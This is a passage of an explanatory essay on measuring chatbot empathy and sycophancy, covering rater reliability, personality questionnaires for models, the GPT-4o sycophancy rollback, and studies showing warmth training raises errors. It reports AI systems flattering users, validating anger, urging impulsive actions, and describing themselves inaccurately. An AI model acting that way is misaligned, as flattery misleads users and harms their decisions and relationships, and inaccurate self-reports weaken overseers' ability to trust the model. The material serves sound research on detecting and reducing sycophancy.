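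Lay readers as a group may have much the same idea of endorsement as the experts, even though a single lay reader's score is very unreliable. By Spearman's formula, averaging three lay readers raises reliability from 0.08 to about 0.21, and averaging two experts raises it from 0.40 to about 0.57. If kappas behave roughly like correlations, even perfect underlying agreement between the groups would appear as only √(0.21 × 0.57), or about 0.35. The observed figure is 0.41. This estimate is rough, since the true reliability of a lay reader could be anywhere from 0 to 0.19. Twenty lay readers per reply would give a usable average, but they might still miss many cases in a yes-or-no vote, because lay readers seem to need stronger evidence than experts before they call something an endorsement.

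The lay readers judged replies to strangers' posts, so they weren't users, despite the paper's title. The person who wrote a post might notice more or less than they did. Chi and colleagues also didn't measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. Endorsement is sometimes correct, for example when a customer blames the shop for a present that came three weeks late.

### Rating one source higher and choosing the other

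People's ratings can also conflict with their own choices. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, researchers at Penn State and the University of Toronto let participants choose whether a human or an AI would write each empathic reply. Each reply actually came from the chosen source, and participants rated it on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Situations | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
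|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | Imagined, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults | From their own lives | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Raters judged overall quality in the first study and empathy in the others. The AI's lead was smaller in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from amateurs whose replies other raters had found highly empathic. Individual preferences also varied. In the first study, 61% of people mostly chose the human and 25% mostly chose the AI.

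Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, and they may have brought different problems to each source, which could distort the comparison. But observers who made no such choice reached a similar verdict. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to other people's experiences and judged the AI's more compassionate, even when they knew which replies it had written.

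In the choice studies, the AI label was always visible and accurate, and people still preferred the AI. Such labels usually lower ratings, so the advantage of the AI's wording must have outweighed that effect. A shop that hides the label during testing will therefore tend to overestimate its ratings from customers who know they are talking to a machine.

The ratings and choices are compatible because people can rate a reply highly and still prefer that someone else write it. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologist Daryl Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows him well. High empathy scores for an assistant are therefore not evidence that customers would rather talk to it than to the shop's staff. To find that out, the shop has to offer both and count how many customers choose each.

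### Whether the user or the expert should be the standard

When users and experts disagree, a developer has to decide whose judgement a new measure should match. A measure of perceived empathy has to match the user's, because perceived empathy is the user's own experience. Cameron argues that researchers should "take people's lived experiences at their word", including when people say they value empathy from a machine. Experts are also an unreliable standard, because they agree least on the judgements where their training should help most, such as whether a reply endorses the user's view or shows understanding.

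One reason to rely on experts is that users can't report what they didn't notice. If a chatbot never mentions another explanation for a cancelled dinner, the user may not realize that one was left out. Users' ratings also change with things unrelated to the reply's quality, such as its label or a few seconds of "thinking" text. And a reply can please users while making their situation worse, so a measure designed to match their ratings would score that reply too highly.

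The developer's claim usually determines whether users or observers are the better standard. If a shop says that its customers feel cared for, an expert who disagrees with the customers is wrong about how they feel. If it says that its assistant doesn't encourage people to blame others, trained readers are the better standard, provided they agree with each other. A claim that empathy gets people to exercise must be tested with step counts rather than anyone's opinion of the chatbot. Chi and colleagues recommend collecting both user ratings and expert-based behaviour scores because different claims need different evidence.

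### Personality questionnaires for models

Asking the assistant about itself takes less work than any of these methods. Simply asking "Are you empathetic?" is no use, as the BlenderBot3 example showed, but psychologists' questionnaires ask about many specific tendencies and include checks on the answers.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case for giving such questionnaires to models. When a journal published the work, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) described it as the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots. The team gave 18 models two tests, one with 300 statements and one with 44, that measure the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. According to Gates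 Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, earlier studies had given a model the whole questionnaire at once, so each answer built on the ones before. This team presented each statement separately.

To produce the variation needed to calculate correlations, the team created 1,250 simulated respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of listing the possible answers. The team then applied the multitrait–multimethod test, with the two questionnaires as the two methods. The same-trait correlations had to exceed the different-trait ones by at least 0.40 on average.

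| Model | Same trait on both tests | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B, not trained to follow instructions | 0.00 | −0.02 |

The best models passed comfortably. But both methods are questionnaires, and a respondent will probably answer both similarly. The variation also came from the self-descriptions and the prompts, so the result shows that GPT-4o can play a character consistently across two tests. It doesn't show whether GPT-4o's answers as itself predict how it treats users.

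Serapio-García and colleagues told models to be, for example, extremely talkative, and found that the instruction changed both the models' questionnaire scores and the social media posts they wrote. So a prompt can affect answers and behaviour together, but a deployer comparing two assistants needs to know whether the one that describes itself as warmer is in fact warmer.

### Self-description against rated behaviour

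Contreras (2026) tested this directly in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Human questionnaires ask about parties and worries, so a poor result might only mean that the questions don't suit a chatbot. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about what models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

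The answers formed five factors: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within scope and withholding opinions), guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests), boldness (originality and confidence), and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers). All five were highly reliable, with Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. Three LLM judges rated the replies, leaving out those from their own companies' models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

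| Factor | Self-description and people | Self-description and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

People and LLM judges mostly agreed about how the models behave, but the models' self-descriptions bore little relation to either group's ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because those ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where human ratings were most reliable and people and judges agreed most, but the models' own answers didn't predict those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two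 standard deviations more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation is 0.40, or 0.71 after correcting for noise, but with only 25 models the uncorrected figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that described themselves as verbose also didn't write noticeably more words (correlation 0.12).

For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against the judges, which are also an automated measure, would have thought it worked. The difference between the two correlations is barely significant (p = 0.04) and needs repeating with more models.

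The study used only 20 prompts, and different ones might have brought out more of the behaviour that the models described. Question format also mattered, because statements to agree with and short scenarios about the same tendencies produced unrelated rankings of the models. A team that trusts the models' self-descriptions would therefore still have to choose which format to rely on.

### Agreeing with everything

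If the answers don't reflect behaviour, their consistency must have another cause. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, trace much of it to response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the statement. Good questionnaires can detect this bias because they include reversed statements. For example, a nervous person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

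On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, the method calculates

trait = 3 + (average for normal statements − average for reversed statements) / 2

bias = (average for normal statements + average for reversed statements) / 2 − 3

| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Calm person | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Model that agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

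The model would score the same as the nervous person on a questionnaire with only normal statements, and the same as the calm person on one with only reversed statements.

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-statement test to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, the averages for normal and reversed statements about neuroticism correlated at −0.82. A negative correlation is expected if the answers depend on the trait, but among models it was +0.68. The share of variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2, which is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models.

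This kind of bias also produces a high alpha. The team examined 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. On those with few or no reversed items, alpha among the models ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On those with about half of their items reversed, it fell to around zero or below, because the bias pushed the two kinds of item in opposite directions after reverse-scoring. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but more biased than the average person. A deployer should therefore ignore a high alpha from a model unless about half of the items are reversed.

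Response bias doesn't fully explain the gap Contreras found. About half of the original statements in that study were reversed, and on most factors models answered reversed and unreversed statements fairly consistently. Those self-descriptions seem coherent but wrong about behaviour, perhaps because training teaches a model how to talk about itself separately from how to act. Meyer and colleagues also studied models in their default state, so their result doesn't contradict Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that a model can play an assigned character well.

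Some researchers still interpret stable answers as a profile of the model. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable psychological-like profiles, but it describes their validity as an open question and leaves checks against behaviour to other work. Stable answers don't show that the profiles are valid, because Meyer and colleagues found that response bias was stable too.

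Chatbots' answers about themselves also change with the language of the questions. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave five chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a 60-item personality test in English and Chinese. They repeated each test 30 times, and changing the language alone measurably changed the results. Contreras cites earlier work in which scores differed by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item.

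Such a shift may reflect a real difference in how a chatbot behaves in Chinese, since Claude's replies differ in warmth between languages. To find out, researchers would have to rate the chatbot's ordinary replies in both languages and check whether they differ in the same direction as the questionnaire scores. Without that comparison, a score from an English questionnaire can't be relied on to show how an assistant treats customers who write in Polish.

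### What a validation study should contain

A shop can test a new warmth score on its own service before relying on it, whether the score comes from a rubric, a survey or an LLM judge. The last column of the table lists results that should make the shop doubt the score.

| Part of the study | What the shop does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Writes down what counts as warmth, and whether a fast refund does | Raters disagree about the meaning of the word |
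| Known differences | Runs a normal, a colder and a warmer version with the same facts and policies | The score puts the versions in the wrong order |
| Two traits, two methods | Has customers and trained observers rate both warmth and clarity | Warmth agrees with clarity better than with the other group's warmth |
| Reliability | Uses several observers per conversation and several questions per customer | The score changes greatly with a different rater or question |
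| Isolated changes | Adds only a sympathetic sentence, then only a neutral one | Sympathy raises clarity, or length raises warmth |
| Real conditions | Keeps the AI label and tests every language the service offers | The score works only in English or only without the label |
| Outcome | Chooses one result in advance, such as repeat contacts | Warmth has no relation to the result it was meant to improve |

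Developers are most likely to skip the deliberately cold version, because they don't want to give customers worse service. The shop can try it on staff or paid testers instead. Without it, the assistants in the study may all be about equally warm, and then correlations will be low even for a good measure.

The sample needs enough conversations, from enough different customers, to support the claim. With 300 conversations from different customers, a correlation of 0.38 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.47. With 25, the interval is from just below zero to 0.67. Ten conversations from one customer add less information than ten from different customers, which is a weakness of the coaching study.

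Those 300 conversations can show that the score separates warm replies from cold ones, but if they come from only three assistants, they can't show that it ranks assistants correctly, because three assistants could easily end up in the right order by luck. A shop that wants to use the score to choose a supplier should include as many candidate assistants as is practical, assign customers to them at random, and check whether the ranking by score matches the customers' ranking.

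## What happens when a measured trait becomes a training target

A warmth score can pass every check in a validation study and still mislead a developer who trains a model to raise it. The study tests the score on ordinary replies, but training changes the replies and rewards any change that raises the score, including changes that don't help the customer.

Suppose the shop's staff answer 100 customers about late parcels, and a program counts a reply as warm if it contains an apology. Staff who apologise are also more likely to send the refund the same day. The shop then trains an assistant to score well on warmth.

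| | Replies | Refund sent the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replies with an apology | 50 | 45 |
| Staff replies without an apology | 50 | 25 |
| Trained assistant, which always apologises | 100 | 70 |

An apology in a staff reply is a good sign, since 90% of customers who received one got a prompt refund, compared with 50% of the others. Training raises the share of warm replies from 50% to 100%, but the share of customers who get a prompt refund stays at 70%. Reply B would earn the same credit for "I'm sorry it missed the birthday" even if nobody had sent the money.

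Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Researchers often call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A chatbot can easily raise its score by apologizing, writing longer replies, or using the same validating template in every message. This does more harm when the easiest way to please a customer is to say something false.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

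OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its model updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

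The customer who wants a refund on day 45, past the shop's 30-day limit, shows how that can happen. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs count for 20% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but our limit is 30 days." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| "You're absolutely right, you deserve your money back!" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

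With both rewards unchanged, the flattering reply scores higher once thumbs ratings make up more than about 29% of the total. OpenAI has not published the weights it used. It calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test tracked sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI launched the update because users seemed to like it. The A/B tests partly measured thumbs clicks, which training had just begun to reward, so the training itself made a good result more likely.

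OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that the main model did nearly three times better than GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages. In early live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further test sets, including one on emotional reliance.

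### Training models to be warmer

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what training for warmth does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

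The rewriting instructions in the first version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) specified empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings. They also specified contractions and an informal style, so the training changed formality as well as warmth.

To check that the models had become warmer, the team used a score called SocioT Warmth. An older language model, GPT-2, estimates how probable a reply is after different introductions. In simplified form,

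warmth = log P(reply after "My friend said") − log P(reply after "The stranger said")

The full version also uses introductions such as "My mentor said" and "The examiner said". Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the original models'.

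The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual accuracy. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than all four averages, so it can only describe particular models or conditions. The size of the increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

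| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

The larger increase in errors when users express false beliefs may be partly arithmetic, because the original models also made more errors in those cases. On plain questions, warmth training multiplied the odds of a mistake by about 1.5. That would raise a 20% error rate to about 28%, a gap of 8 points, but a 40% error rate to about 51%, a gap of 11. Users who express false beliefs could therefore see a larger increase in wrong answers even if warmth training had the same proportional effect on the odds.

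To test whether any retraining would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Reply length explained little of the effect of warmth training, since adjusting for it only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

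### A contrary result from small models

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused most of the decline. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version kept the original replies, another made them all warm, and an adaptive version matched the tone to the request, using warmth only for emotional or personal messages. The table averages their published changes across the three models.

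| Test | Original replies | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (points) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia (points) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical questions (points) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| Quality of counselling replies (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.50 | +0.60 | −0.38 |

Accuracy fell about as much without any change of tone, so warmth can't be the main cause in these models. Both studies may be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models and trained on about a tenth as many conversations. Their smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge, while the larger ones showed no such drop. This suggests that small models forget more during any retraining.

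Shi and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether warmth increases sycophancy. Before any training, their three models resisted the user's opinion in only 4% to 6% of test items, so they could hardly become more sycophantic.

In a second experiment, the team built a smaller training set that resembled the tests more closely, and most of the loss of factual accuracy disappeared. But training on uniformly warm replies lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on an honesty test, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Adaptive training raised scores by an average of 2 points. Both versions used the same prompts, so the difference came from the replies. But the adaptive replies also corrected mistaken users more firmly, which may matter more than their tone.

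The team also used empathy directly as a reward, in a single training run on Qwen2.5 7B. An LLM judge scored three aspects of empathy, and the reward took their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so warm wording alone could not get a high reward. Counselling scores rose from 3.59 to 3.92 on a five-point scale, while trivia and honesty each fell by about 6 points. The honesty test had only 125 questions, so the fall in honesty could be due to chance. The judge also rated each reply's accuracy, but no reply was checked against a correct answer.

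Their paper also casts doubt on SocioT Warmth as a measure of empathy. Of two replies to the same question, the one that people found more empathic scored higher only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that reply 80% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues' human ratings are therefore better evidence than their SocioT Warmth scores that the training worked.

None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, and companies that train those models can train for warmth while also rewarding accuracy. The experiments are much closer to what a business does when it fine-tunes a small open model on friendly chats.

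### Measuring flattery separately from warmth

Sycophancy needs a measure that ignores tone, because a warm reply can disagree with the user ("I'm so sorry, but the limit is 30 days") and a cold one can be sycophantic ("Correct. You are entitled to a refund"). *SWAYed by False Premises* uses pairs of prompts with identical facts but opposite suggestions from the user, so any difference between the answers comes from the suggestion. For the shop, one customer might write "I think day 45 is within the limit" and another "I think day 45 is too late".

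The usual measure of sycophancy is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model changes its answer to match the user's. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates cases by whether the model's answer and the user's opinion are correct, which a single rate doesn't show.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, user wrong: answers changed | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
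| Assistant wrong, user right: answers changed | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Correct answers after the user objects | 30 | 70 |

Suppose one chatbot gives in to mistaken users and another changes its answer only when users correct a real error. If a developer trained both to lower their flip rate, which is how often they change an answer after a user disagrees, the first would improve and the second would get worse. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this.

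Personal advice rarely has a correct answer, so researchers compare the model's verdict with people's. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models. An LLM judge marked whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do, and the team excluded replies that took no clear position. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models did so 48 percentage points more often, which is more than twice the human rate. The paper's headline figure of "49% more often" therefore seems to mean percentage points.

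The team also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is at fault in a dispute. The voters had blamed the poster every time, but the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases. Some of these affirmations may be honest disagreements with the voters. Adding posts where the voters had cleared the poster would help distinguish disagreement from flattery, because a flattering model affirms both groups about equally, while a model with sound judgement affirms the cleared posters far more often.

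Tests that score single replies can also miss agreement that builds up over a conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic described a test in which a new model continues a real conversation that an older model had handled badly. In the sycophancy version, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic attributes the result to a trade-off between warmth and avoiding sycophancy.

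### What flattery does to users

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. The reply was written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Affirmation raised participants' belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.45. Style had no significant effect on either measure. Making a flattering assistant sound less friendly is therefore unlikely to remove its influence.

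In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one | Change |
|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% |

Participants also rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better and trusted it more. The study measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show whether fewer people apologised in the following weeks. It had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise.

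*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar conflict between what users like and what benefits them. In an experiment by Hall and Hart, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed it more and wanted to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer messages. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effects as the agreeable one.

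### Safeguards

A developer who trains for warmth should also report accuracy, and test it on both emotional and plain messages. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, except Llama-8b, matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The shop could ask its chatbot about the 30-day limit in four ways: plainly, with "My son cried all evening", with "I'm sure it's 60 days", and with both. Shi and colleagues built a larger test of this kind by adding emotional remarks to 1,664 questions. Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering. Honesty improved, however, so a result on one task doesn't predict the result on another.

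Limiting warmth to emotional messages may avoid some of the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62% when it was prompted to be warm to everyone, although the strict marking may have penalised reworded answers. It scored 75% when prompted to be warm only on emotional topics. But this second prompt lowered the quality of its counselling replies from 3.67 to 3.35, so developers have to check that the model is still warm where users need it.

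Developers should keep some measures out of training. If an LLM judge supplies the reward, a different judge should assess the result, and preferably people should too. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in such conversations. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of guidance, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement because the new data did not target them.

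A measure kept out of training can still become a target if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of the shop's assistant each satisfy 70% of customers, and the shop tests each on 200 conversations. The highest of the ten scores will be about 75% on average, purely by chance. The shop should therefore test the top-scoring version again on new conversations before reporting its score.

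Later outcomes can reveal harm that immediate ratings miss, but how often users come back is a poor measure, since flattery made people in both experiments more inclined to return. For refunds, payment records and repeat contacts are better evidence. For advice about a quarrel, a developer could ask a few weeks later whether the two people had made up. There is little evidence yet on how well such follow-ups prevent sycophancy. They are also slow, because the effects of bad advice may take months to appear, whereas OpenAI's A/B tests could collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings within days.
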